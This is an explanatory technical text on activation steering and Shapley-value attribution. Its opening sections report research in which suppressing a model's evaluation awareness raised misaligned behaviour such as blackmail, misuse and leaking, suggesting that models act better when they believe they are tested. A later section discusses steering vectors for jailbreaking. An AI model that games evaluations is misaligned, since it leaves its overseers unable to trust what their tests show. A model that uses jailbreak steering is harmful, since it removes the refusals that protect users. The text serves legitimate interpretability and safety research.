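Developers also use steering to interpret their own safety tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so developers suppress that recognition and check whether its behaviour gets worse. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Its researchers steered the model with vectors from contrasts, such as fictional versus real scenarios, and with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many candidate features. The model mentioned tests less often and sometimes gave more misaligned responses.

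Anthropic (2026) investigated evaluation awareness again in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing this awareness modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic infers that the model may be more likely to take part in harmful misuse in realistic deployment than its evaluations suggest. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a passage about the controls, apparently from the same card. One vector raised misaligned behaviour above the rate of an unsteered Claude Opus 4.5, while the other vectors and random controls had much smaller effects.

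The inference about deployment requires that the vector reduce awareness itself and not just mentions of it, that this reduction cause the increase in misbehaviour, and that the steered model resemble the deployed one. The effect doesn't have to be proportional to the vector's strength, because the inference concerns the strength that Anthropic tested. The model also doesn't have to represent awareness as a single direction.

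The evidence is mixed on whether steering reduces a model's awareness of being evaluated. Mowshowitz reports that steering made Claude Opus 4.6 talk less about tests but had little effect on its unspoken awareness. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a model produces a marker that is sensitive to whether a prompt looks like an evaluation. A line in the prompt denying that it was an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, and steering vectors had less effect. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* reports a more favourable result. Researchers trained a model to use Python type hints during evaluations but not in deployment, and adding a steering vector made the model act during an evaluation as if it were deployed. That test had a known right answer, but the researchers had deliberately trained the behaviour it measured.

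Researchers need good controls to show that misbehaviour rises because evaluation awareness falls. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), features for sycophancy raised evaluation awareness in GPT-OSS 20B about as much as features for scheming. The UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's procedure on the open-weight model GLM-5, using a scenario that tempts the model into blackmail. As Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a vector made from sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate as much as a vector for evaluation awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, and steering towards the top shelf led the model to say it was in a test. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming of evaluations.

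*Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* steers Qwen3.6 27B with a vector for grading by a script rather than a person. A commenter on the post compared this vector with one random vector of the same length in scenarios where the model can commit murder or leak information. The commenter's published figures also allow a check on the steering strength.

| Vector and scenario | Dose −0.3 | Dose −0.1 | Dose +0.1 | Dose +0.3 |
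|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading vector, murder | 14% | 54% | 88% | 84% |
| Random vector, murder | 54% | 66% | 72% | 36% |
| Grading vector, leaking | 34% | 72% | 88% | 92% |
| Random vector, leaking | 94% | 78% | 62% | 48% |

In the leaking scenario, the random vector moved the rate by 46 points between the extreme doses, compared with 58 for the grading vector. In the murder scenario, the random vector produced lower rates at both +0.3 and −0.3 than at the smaller doses. The squared term can produce this pattern, but the proportional term can't, because its effect changes sign with the dose. The pattern remains after converting the rates to log-odds.

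One control vector is too few to show how much the effects of unrelated vectors vary. If a researcher tests 19 unrelated vectors at matched strength and the original vector's label makes no difference, the labelled vector still has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest effect. The kind of control also matters, because the shelf vector comes from real differences between activations and so may disturb the network more than random numbers do. *SteerCheck* (2026) considers a stricter control, a vector built the same way as the original but with randomized signs, and measures how much of the target direction remains.

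It is harder to tell whether the steered model resembles the deployed one. Anthropic suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may recognize misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, in which case it would also do so with real users. Suppressing its awareness of being tested would then remove a safeguard that the deployed model still has, and the steered results would overstate the risk. Mowshowitz thinks this should be fairly easy to test. One way would be to check whether the same direction is active when the model refuses harmful requests in records of real use.

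## Adding several steering vectors at once

A developer may want to change more than one trait, for example to make a model's answers both concise and expert. The simplest way is to make a steering vector for each trait and add both, which changes the activation h to h + αv + βu. This also assumes that each vector keeps its effect when the other is present. That assumption can fail even when each vector works reliably on its own.

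### Overlap and joint response

Let f be the log-odds of a concise answer, v the vector for concise and u the vector for expert. For small doses,

f(h + αv + βu) ≈ f(h) + (effect of αv alone) + (effect of βu alone) + αβ·vᵀHu,

where H again describes how the slopes of f change with the activation.

If the vectors overlap, adding u also moves the activation along v, so u affects concision even when added alone. The total effect can still be the sum of the separate effects, in which case a researcher could predict it by testing each vector alone on both traits. The cross term, αβ·vᵀHu, is an interaction that appears only when both vectors are present, so a researcher can't detect it by testing them separately.

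Perpendicular vectors can interact too. For example, the x and y directions are perpendicular, but in 2x + 3y + 4xy they interact through the 4xy term. If f is linear, vectors don't interact, however much they overlap.

Layer normalization makes perpendicular steering vectors weaken one another. Suppose the activation and all the steering vectors have length 10 and are perpendicular, and the network rescales their sum to length 1. With one steering vector, its component in the rescaled sum is 0.71. With two, each has a component of 0.58, and with four, 0.45. The original activation's component shrinks by the same amount, so as researchers add vectors, we expect each steered trait to weaken and the text to become less coherent.

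Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved an exact version of the cross term for two changes to the residual stream, with H averaged over the activations between the four cases (neither change, either one, or both). They also measured interactions in GPT-2 small, on a task that requires choosing the right name, by replacing the outputs of attention heads with those from a different prompt. Replacing the 26 heads known to matter for the task lowered the log-odds of the right name by 4.75, and replacing the other 118 lowered them by 1.44. Replacing all 144 lowered them by 3.68, which is 2.51 less than the sum of the separate effects. These changes aren't steering vectors, but they show that an interaction inside a language model can be larger than one of the separate effects.

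### Working out the overlap

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, measured the angles between vectors for five conversational tones at layer 14 of Llama 3.2 3B. The cosine was −0.45 between the concise and expert vectors and +0.46 between the casual and empathetic vectors. When two vectors of length 1 are added, the component of their sum along either one is 1 plus the cosine between them.

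| Pair | Cosine | Push along each vector | Strength needed for a push of 1 | Length of the total shift at that strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and expert | −0.45 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| Perpendicular vectors | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Casual and empathetic | +0.46 | 1.46 | 0.68 | 1.17 |

A developer can correct for overlap between steering vectors by changing their strengths. For opposed vectors, this requires a larger total shift, so the non-linear terms matter more. The calculation also assumes that the network reads each trait along that trait's steering vector, which is often only roughly true.

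Unequal vector lengths make the interference worse. In a separate set of personality traits, Ghasemi and colleagues found that the longest vector was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If an opposed pair with a cosine of −0.45 had that ratio, the push along the shorter vector would be 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26, so the sum would push that trait backwards. The angles and relative lengths vary by layer, so choosing another layer changes the interference but doesn't necessarily remove it.

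Overlap can also be small. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that a vector for nervousness also increased carelessness, a correlated trait, but only 18% as much as it increased nervousness.

The figures in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) can be used to check which cause is responsible. The researchers wanted a model that was warmer but less sycophantic, a combination that might suit a therapy chatbot.

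| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, if log-odds add | 45.0% | 30.5% |

Steering both traits at once made the model much colder, by almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. The sycophancy vector has a large side effect on warmth, and the warmth vector is too weak to offset it. Sycophancy was 6.5 points above the additive prediction, which may reflect a small interaction.

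### Combining writing styles

Subbiah and colleagues tested four ways of combining the vectors for their 36 writing traits:

- **Orthogonalized:** subtract from the second vector its component along the first, then add both at their tuned strengths.
- **Different layers:** add each vector at its own layer and tuned strength.
- **Tuned mean:** average the two vectors after multiplying each by its tuned strength, so each gets half its usual dose.
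- **Unit norm:** rescale each vector to length 1, average them, and multiply by one shared strength.

The table gives their results for two vectors at a time. Expression and coherence are again scores out of 100, and the figures in brackets are the change in expression compared with using one vector alone.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B, expression | Qwen2.5 7B, coherence | Llama 3.1 8B, expression | Llama 3.1 8B, coherence |
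|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalized | 46.8 (−28.5) | 36.8 | 56.5 (−15.7) | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 (−26.6) | 40.5 | 53.0 (−18.9) | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 (−29.9) | 47.9 | 52.3 (−19.9) | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 (−40.1) | 97.0 | 46.2 (−25.7) | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 (−20.1) | 75.9 | 49.2 (−22.7) | 87.6 |

With two vectors, every method lost at least 15 points of trait expression, and only the unit-norm methods kept average coherence above 75. One trait often dominated the other. On summaries and emails, expression fell further as Subbiah and colleagues added a third and fourth vector. With four, most methods expressed the traits barely or not at all, and all but the unit-norm methods produced incoherent text.

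Some of this loss occurs because each vector's strength was tuned separately, which left little room for a second vector at full strength. The unit-norm methods have the opposite problem, because averaging four perpendicular vectors gives each one only a quarter of the shared strength. Their coherence rose as traits were added, which suggests that the steering had become too weak.

The experiment provides little evidence of how much overlap contributed. When two traits had different tuned layers, the orthogonalized and tuned-mean methods were identical to the different-layers method. The experiment also didn't test a plain sum at a single layer to compare with the orthogonalized one.

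### Combining a language with a behaviour

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, had more success with plain addition. They used vectors for the language of the answer, conciseness and jailbreaking (complying with requests the model would normally refuse). They tested four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and chose each vector's layer and strength by testing that vector alone. The language vector worked best at an early layer, and the two behaviour vectors worked best nearer the middle.

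The score combines success on each attribute with the relevance of the answer, and penalizes a low value on any of them. In all four models, adding the language and jailbreak vectors, which were almost perpendicular, scored higher on average than asking for both in the prompt. Adding the language and conciseness vectors generally scored lower than prompting and varied more between languages. Adding all three vectors scored higher than prompting in every model, again with more variation.

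Beating a prompt doesn't test additivity, especially when the model often refuses what the prompt asks, so a comparison with language steering alone is more informative. In Qwen2.5 32B, adding the jailbreak vector lowered the score only for German and Russian, whose vectors overlapped most with it in late layers. Kang and colleagues consider this preliminary evidence that vectors must be nearly perpendicular to combine well. The overlap between the language and conciseness vectors was also small, and it was largest in late layers, after the point where they added the vectors. It was higher for languages that need more tokens, so it may partly reflect text length.

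### Why the results differ

The traits probably explain part of the difference. A model can answer in German and comply with a request without one change interfering with the other, whereas two writing styles may require conflicting changes to the same sentences. The tuning also differed. Subbiah and colleagues pushed each style close to the limit of coherence, while Kang and colleagues chose strengths that balanced the attribute against relevance. Kang and colleagues also used some larger models, but size can't fully explain the difference because their 8-billion-parameter Llama model combined language and jailbreaking successfully too.

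A third experiment suggests that plain addition can work poorly even when the vectors are nearly perpendicular. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) combined nine languages with 14 behavioural directions in nine models. The directions were again nearly perpendicular, but plain addition scored only 49.6 out of 100, compared with 72.4 for prompting. One difference is that they added each vector at every layer with the same strength, instead of choosing one layer for each. They also used more behaviours and mixed the languages of the questions, so vector placement may not be the only reason for the lower score.

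They also measured how much steering damaged general knowledge in two Llama models. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one vector and 41.6% with two. If the second vector had lowered accuracy by as much as the first, accuracy would have been about 54%. The extra loss suggests that the two vectors' effects interact, although averages over different attributes are only a rough test of this.

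Steering vectors can interfere with one another even when they are added at different layers. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) explains that researchers fit each vector to unsteered activations, but a vector added at an early layer changes the activations that reach later layers. A vector added at a later layer may then no longer match its trait.

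### What each remedy can remove

Orthogonalization can remove the overlap between vectors but not the cross term. The version that Subbiah and colleagues used also favours whichever vector comes first. For the concise and expert vectors, it restores the push along the first from 0.55 to 1 but reduces the push along the second from 0.55 to 0.35. Orthogonalization may also remove a part of the vector that is necessary for the trait. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that making personality vectors strictly perpendicular reduced the dependencies between traits but substantially weakened the steering. Gao and colleagues also point out that researchers can't make every concept independent this way if there are more concepts than dimensions.

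Ogasawara and colleagues instead change the coordinates so that each steering vector has its own axis. Adding an amount c to one coordinate and converting back adds c times the original vector, exactly as plain addition does, so the new coordinates can help only by changing the step sizes. One version sets each coordinate to a target value instead of adding a fixed amount, so the step depends on the current activation. With both traits steered, their methods raised warmth from 30% to 42% or 43%, still well below its unsteered level of 61.5%, and left sycophancy at 51.5%.

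Rotating an activation preserves its length. Researchers can give each trait its own plane and rotate the activation in one plane after another, but the planes may overlap and the order can affect the result. Ghasemi and colleagues tested several versions of this approach for empathy and sycophancy. Empathy rose from 6.75 out of 10 to at most 7.56, while sycophancy stayed at about 2. Their method, ORBIT, rotates the activation once within a space that contains all the planes, and only at tokens where a trait is lacking. With ORBIT, empathy rose to 8.75 and sycophancy to 3.44.

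When steering for concise and expert together, ORBIT averaged 7.03, compared with 6.91 for the best combination of separate rotations and 6.63 without steering. These vectors still oppose each other, because ORBIT rotates towards a weighted sum of the trait directions. With equal weights, only 0.52 of the rotated part's length lies along each direction, compared with 0.71 if the directions were perpendicular. ORBIT can also add vectors after the rotation, with strengths that vary by token. In Qwen2.5 7B, the average score for pairs of personality traits was about 1.7 without steering, 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with both, so more than half the gain came from adding vectors.

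Classifier-guided steering replaces the fixed sum of vectors with a direction computed for each activation. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) trains one non-linear classifier to detect all the traits from an activation, then moves the activation in the direction that raises the classifier's scores for the desired ones. This direction depends on all the traits together, so the method can account for overlap between them. But the classifier uses activations from only one layer and doesn't model how later layers will respond, so cross terms can remain.

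Gurgurov and colleagues compared several of these methods with one that still adds the vectors but varies their strengths. They trained gates, small linear functions that compute each vector's strength from the activation at each layer and token. The four versions of addition in the table use the same directions.

| Method | Average score, language with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Addition, constant strengths | 49.6 |
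| Addition, gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Addition, second gate trained with the first active | 78.3 |
| Addition, gates trained together | 82.5 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |
| Classifier-guided steering | 43.2 |

Gates trained together can compensate for both overlap and cross terms, because their training rewards the right output with both vectors active. The vectors were already nearly perpendicular, so overlap can't explain much of the 17.7-point gain over separate training. Interactions may not explain all of it either, because the joint gates also had extra training on examples that showed both attributes.

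In these experiments, adding vectors was less of a problem than choosing a fixed strength for each one in isolation. If the vectors' effects added, a developer could test 36 vectors one at a time and then use any combination of them. Otherwise, the developer may have to test or train each combination separately, and there are 630 possible pairs and 58,905 possible groups of four.

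## How Shapley values divide credit among interacting inputs

When inputs interact, whether they are steering vectors, phrases of a prompt or features in a loan application, part of their joint effect belongs to no single input. Anyone who wants one number per input has to decide how to divide that part, and the Shapley value is the best-known rule for doing this. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to value a player's position in a game where players gain by cooperating. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

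### The formula

Let v(S) be a model's output when only the inputs in a set S are present. Adding input i changes the output by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is the marginal contribution of i to S. With d inputs, the Shapley value of i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering of all the inputs. The formula therefore gives i's average marginal contribution over all the orders of adding the inputs.

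In the function 2x + 3y + 4xy, suppose each input is 1 when present and 0 when absent. Adding x first raises the output by 2, and adding y then raises it by 7. In the other order, y adds 3 and x adds 6. Each input's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 4 for x and 5 for y.

The formula splits every interaction equally among the inputs involved. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) explains this with dividends, which Harsanyi defined in 1963. The dividend of a set is its output minus the dividends of all its smaller subsets, so for a pair it equals the interaction. Here the dividends are 2 for x, 3 for y and 4 for the pair, and each input gets its own dividend plus half of the 4. With three inputs, each would get a third of the trio's dividend.

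An exact calculation needs the output for all 2^d sets of inputs, more than a million for 20 inputs. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible for more than 20 inputs. However, averaging each input's contribution over a random sample of orders gives an unbiased estimate.

### Efficiency and additivity

Shapley proved that his formula is the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms. Textbooks usually state four, for games in which the output with no inputs is 0:

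- **Efficiency**, or completeness: the values of all the inputs sum to the output with every input present.
- **Symmetry:** if two inputs make the same marginal contribution to every set that contains neither, they get the same value.
- **Dummy:** an input that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if we add two games together, each input's value is the sum of its values in the two games.

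To prove uniqueness, consider a game whose value is c when every member of some set T is present and zero otherwise. The dummy axiom gives zero to inputs outside T, and symmetry and efficiency give each member of T an equal share of c. Every game is a sum of such games, one for each set, with c equal to the set's dividend, so additivity determines the Shapley values of every game.

Efficiency and additivity are easy to confuse, but a rule can satisfy either without the other. Efficiency is about adding up the credit of all inputs in one game, and additivity is about adding up one input's credit across several games. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule that satisfies every axiom except additivity by giving dummy inputs nothing and splitting the total equally among the rest. For 2x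 + 3y + 4xy, it gives each input 4.5, but applying it separately to 2x, 3y and 4xy and adding the results gives 4 to x and 5 to y. The Banzhaf value, which gives every set S the same weight, is additive but not efficient. If there are three inputs and an output of 1 requires all of them, each gets 1/4, so the credits add up to only 3/4.

Neither axiom requires the model to be additive. The attributions are additive even when the function consists entirely of interactions. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) calls attributions "a kind of forced linearization" of the function.

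### SHAP

Machine-learning practitioners mostly know the Shapley value through SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method for explaining single predictions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the explanation as a small model in its own right,

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d,

where zᵢ is 1 if input i is present and 0 if it is absent. This small model has to match the original when every input is present and when none is, but not in between. For 2x + 3y + 4xy, it is 4z₁ + 5z₂, which is correct for both inputs together but 2 too high for either one alone.

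Lundberg and Lee prove that a weighted linear regression on the outputs for all sets of inputs gives the Shapley values. The full and empty sets have infinite weight, so the regression fits them exactly. With two inputs, the two remaining sets have equal weight, which is why both errors in the example are 2. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) also describe the Shapley value as an additive approximation, but find its weights unintuitive.

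Lundberg and Lee derive uniqueness from three conditions, without assuming symmetry. The most important, consistency, requires that an input's attribution not fall when the model changes so that each of that input's marginal contributions rises or stays the same. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a counterexample to the claim that consistency implies symmetry. A rule that always adds x before y satisfies all three conditions and assigns 2 to x and 7 to y in the example, so uniqueness needs symmetry as a separate condition.

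### What it means to remove an input

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so researchers have to replace it with something. They can use a fixed baseline value, average over the feature's values across the whole dataset while ignoring the inputs that are still present (the marginal method), or average only over values that occur together with those inputs (the conditional method). SHAP's definition is conditional, but according to Kumar and colleagues, its general-purpose algorithm assumes that features are independent, which makes the calculation marginal.

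Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which the marginal and conditional methods divide credit differently. A model outputs y² and does not use x. In the data, x and y are both 5 in one very rare case, and otherwise x is 1 and y is 1 or 2 equally often. The average output is about 2.5 and the output in the rare case is 25, so there are 22.5 points to divide. The marginal method gives all of them to y. The conditional method gives 11.25 to each input, because anyone who learns that x is 5 can infer that y is 5. The conditional method also gave non-zero attributions to all seven of the features that a ten-feature diabetes model did not use.

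An auditor who suspects that a model discriminates through a proxy may want correlated features to share credit, but an engineer who wants to know which features the model uses will not. The marginal method suits the engineer better, but it tests the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur. For example, if one feature is the product of two others, replacing it alone creates an impossible input. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which researchers built models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on such artificial inputs, so the attributions made the models look fair.

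### Two prompts with the same attributions

Suppose a prompt contains two phrases, P and Q, and the model's answer is scored 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. In one case, the model gives a harmful answer only when both phrases are present, perhaps because P contains an encoded request and Q explains the code. In another, P and Q are both jailbreaks, and either is enough to get a harmful answer.

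| | Both phrases needed | Either phrase enough |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Output with P alone or Q alone | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |
| Shapley value of each phrase | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Drop in output after deleting one phrase | 1 | 0 |

When both phrases are needed, the one added last gets the full credit of 1, and when either is enough, the one added first gets it. Each phrase comes first in half the orders and last in the other half, so it gets 1/2 in both cases. With two inputs, an input's Shapley value is the average of the effect of adding it alone and the effect of deleting it from the complete prompt. The average doesn't show the difference between those two effects, which is the interaction.

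Deleting one phrase will stop the harmful output in one case and change nothing in the other, but a developer can't tell from the attributions which will happen. A Shapley value of 0 can also mislead. If P alone or Q alone triggers the harmful answer but the two together don't, both phrases get a value of 0, although deleting either one from a prompt that contains both would trigger the harmful answer.

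Verdinelli and Wasserman see no reason to expect importance to be additive when inputs interact. They study importance across a whole dataset and prefer to measure how much worse predictions become without each feature. The equivalent for a prompt is to delete one phrase at a time. This does distinguish the two cases in the table, because both phrases score 1 in one case and 0 in the other. But someone who sees the two zeros could conclude that neither phrase matters, even though deleting both would stop the harmful answer.

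Duplicating an input also changes the shares. Suppose both phrases are needed and the prompt contains Q twice, with one copy being enough. P now gets 2/3 and each copy of Q gets 1/6, so Q's total share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 even though the model responds as before. Kumar and colleagues derive the general version of this for duplicated features. They also describe a beetle whose wings grow long only at certain temperatures and only if it has at least one of two mutations. The structure is the same, so temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. People tend to prefer the necessary cause as an explanation, and temperature does rank first, but a reader couldn't tell from the 2/3 alone that it is necessary.

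Retraining a model with a new random seed can change which of several correlated features it relies on. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful to a single model, stable under retraining and complete at once. Rankings from single models reverse up to half the time. Averaging over several models makes the ranking stable but leaves correlated features tied.

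These losses are unavoidable because Shapley values summarize many outputs in a few numbers. Ten phrases, for example, have 1,023 non-empty combinations, each with its own output, but only ten Shapley values. Some methods, such as the Shapley–Taylor index, also give values for interactions between inputs.

### Equal shares for unequal inputs

Kumar and colleagues argue that the axioms themselves suit additive models better than other models. Their main example is a model that multiplies independent features, each with a mean of zero. Removing any feature means averaging over its values, which makes the average output zero. As in the prompt that needs both phrases, every feature must be present for the output to be nonzero, so each of the d features gets an equal share, f(x)/d.

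If a model multiplies three features that each have a mean of zero, and their values are 10, 1 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each feature gets 1/3 of the credit. Equal shares are reasonable for comparing the output with the average, since replacing any feature with its mean would make the product zero. But they don't help in deciding which feature to change. Adding 0.1 to the smallest feature doubles the product, while adding 0.1 to the largest raises it by 1%. The shares also depend on the scale of the output. If we explain the base-10 logarithm of the product instead, with a baseline of 1 for each feature, the features don't interact and their attributions are 1, 0 and −1.

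They find the additivity axiom the hardest to justify. They point out that the sum of two games often has no clear meaning, and quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two". The sum does have a meaning for a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, also showed that the axioms need to hold only for games made by adding and subtracting parts of the original game. That weakens the objection, but it doesn't explain why a user who wants to know what to change should care about sums of games.

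Another of their examples has only one input, so there are no interactions and no credit to divide. A person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone with x = 1 gets a score of 2, and the average score is 0, so x gets an attribution of 2. This person might conclude that a higher x would help, but any change in x would lower the score. The wrong conclusion comes from the curve in the score and from treating a comparison with the average as advice about which way to change x.

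A feature that settles the prediction can even get less credit than features that can't change it. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a classifier with three on-or-off features. If the first is on, the class is always 1. If it is off, the class is 0, 2 or 3, depending on the other two. When only the first feature is on, its Shapley value is −0.04, while the other two get −0.17 and −0.29. The first feature sometimes raises the average class and sometimes lowers it, depending on which other features are already known, so its contributions nearly cancel. Treating class labels as quantities, as this calculation does, is questionable, but Huang and Marques-Silva had earlier found such reversals in yes-or-no classifiers.

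*Explainable AI needs formalization* raises a different objection, that Shapley values give credit to suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the target. A model can use such a variable to cancel the noise in another one. For example, a logistic-regression probe for deception can subtract a feature that is pure noise from one that mixes the deception signal with the same noise. The credit then correctly describes the model, and is wrong only as a claim about which variables are statistically linked to the target. This happens in linear models too, so reporting interactions wouldn't prevent it.

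### The impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. One clinical-trial study concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the trial's survival results. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such inferences can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

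- **Complete:** the attributions sum to f(x) minus the model's average output over a baseline distribution.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

"Linear" here concerns only models without interactions, so it differs from the additivity axiom. Marginal SHAP has both properties, and integrated gradients has them under mild smoothness conditions. Integrated gradients adds up a model's gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input.

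The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline distribution must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. Second, for any given behaviour inside the neighbourhood, the set of possible models must include one that behaves that way there and is piecewise linear outside it. Common neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function.

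For any two behaviours near x, such as rising and falling, the rates at which a user is guaranteed to recognize each one from the attribution alone add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the feature's current value be 0 and its baseline 1, so completeness makes the attribution f(0) − f(1). Suppose one model is f(z) = z between −0.2 and 0.2, and another is f(z) = −z over the same range. Both models output 0 at the current value, and we can extend each beyond 0.2 with a straight line that reaches −1 at the baseline. Both then have an attribution of 1, although raising the feature slightly increases the first model's output and decreases the second's. We could give either model any other attribution by choosing a different line.

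The general proof uses sums of such one-feature functions, so it doesn't involve interactions. The attribution fails because completeness makes it depend on the output at a distant baseline, which may be unrelated to the slope at x.

This is a worst case over all models in a rich class, but simple models can also fail often. Bilodeau and colleagues consider functions of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. Under their conditions on x and the baseline, the attribution differs in sign from the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

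### The tests on eight datasets

They also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and computed attributions for 20 examples. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether raising the feature gave a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

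SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. On some tabular datasets, simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near x did much better. On images, every method performed close to guessing, so those results don't show that complete and linear methods are worse than others.

Part of the failure on the question about direction may come from how the researchers read the attributions. They took a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. In a linear model, the marginal SHAP attribution is w(x − mean), where w is the feature's weight. If w is positive and x is below its mean, the attribution is negative even though raising x would raise the output. This reading would therefore fail about half the time on a linear model whose features are evenly spread around their means. Integrated gradients generally did better with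 each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean, which fits this explanation because no value lies below the minimum. The problem doesn't affect the question about sensitivity, which used only the size of the attribution, or the theorem, which covers every possible way of reading the attribution.

### Ways around the theorem

The gradient isn't complete and doesn't depend on a baseline. It gives the slope at x, so for small enough changes it can always distinguish a sensitive model from an insensitive one. It can fail for larger changes, because the slope may be different a short distance away.

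Users can also change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a watermark that covers ten pixels of an X-ray. They ask whether changing those pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, assuming that the output can't change faster than the pixels do. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a single pixel, their formula gives a 92% chance of detection with five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels because the test has to search their combinations.

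Restricting the class of models also helps. If a user knows that the model is linear, dividing the SHAP attribution by x − mean recovers the weight exactly, unless x equals the mean. The theorem also covers only marginal SHAP and users who see the attribution at a single input. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but haven't proved one.

### Fair division

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the values are meant to divide credit, not to predict the effect of a change. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) presents SHAP as a way to divide a total fairly and consistently, and Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes the value as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects. By that standard, 1/2 is right for both prompts. P and Q play the same role within each prompt, so they should get equal credit regardless of what would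 happen if a developer deleted one.

This defence is most convincing when there is something to divide, such as a payment among people who supplied data. Even then, the shares depend on what counts as absence, whether copies count separately and which orders are relevant. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant that gives up symmetry by counting only orders in which causes come before their effects.

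Many users don't treat SHAP values as fair shares. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists misunderstood what SHAP calculated but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. Developers who state how they removed inputs can correctly report that a phrase accounts for half the difference between an output and its baseline, averaged over all orders of adding the inputs. They can't infer that the phrase is necessary, that deleting it would halve the output, or that the model would respond in any particular way to a small change.

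A few extra runs can show when the shares should not be read as effects. For each input, a developer can compare the effect of adding it alone with the effect of deleting it from the complete input, which takes 2d + 2 runs for d inputs. If the two effects differ, the input interacts with at least one other. With only two inputs, if the effects agree, there is no interaction and the Shapley value equals both. With three or more, interactions can cancel out, so agreement is evidence that there are none, but not proof.

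## Attribution scores for prompts, rewards and training data

Comparing the effect of adding an input with the effect of deleting it can show that the input interacts with others, but not which ones. In a prompt of several hundred words, finding them is a large search problem. The same difficulty arises when developers divide a reward among the parts of a response, or trace a model's behaviour to its training data. How much harm an additive score does depends on whether developers need the right total or the right effect for each part.

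### Finding interactions in long prompts

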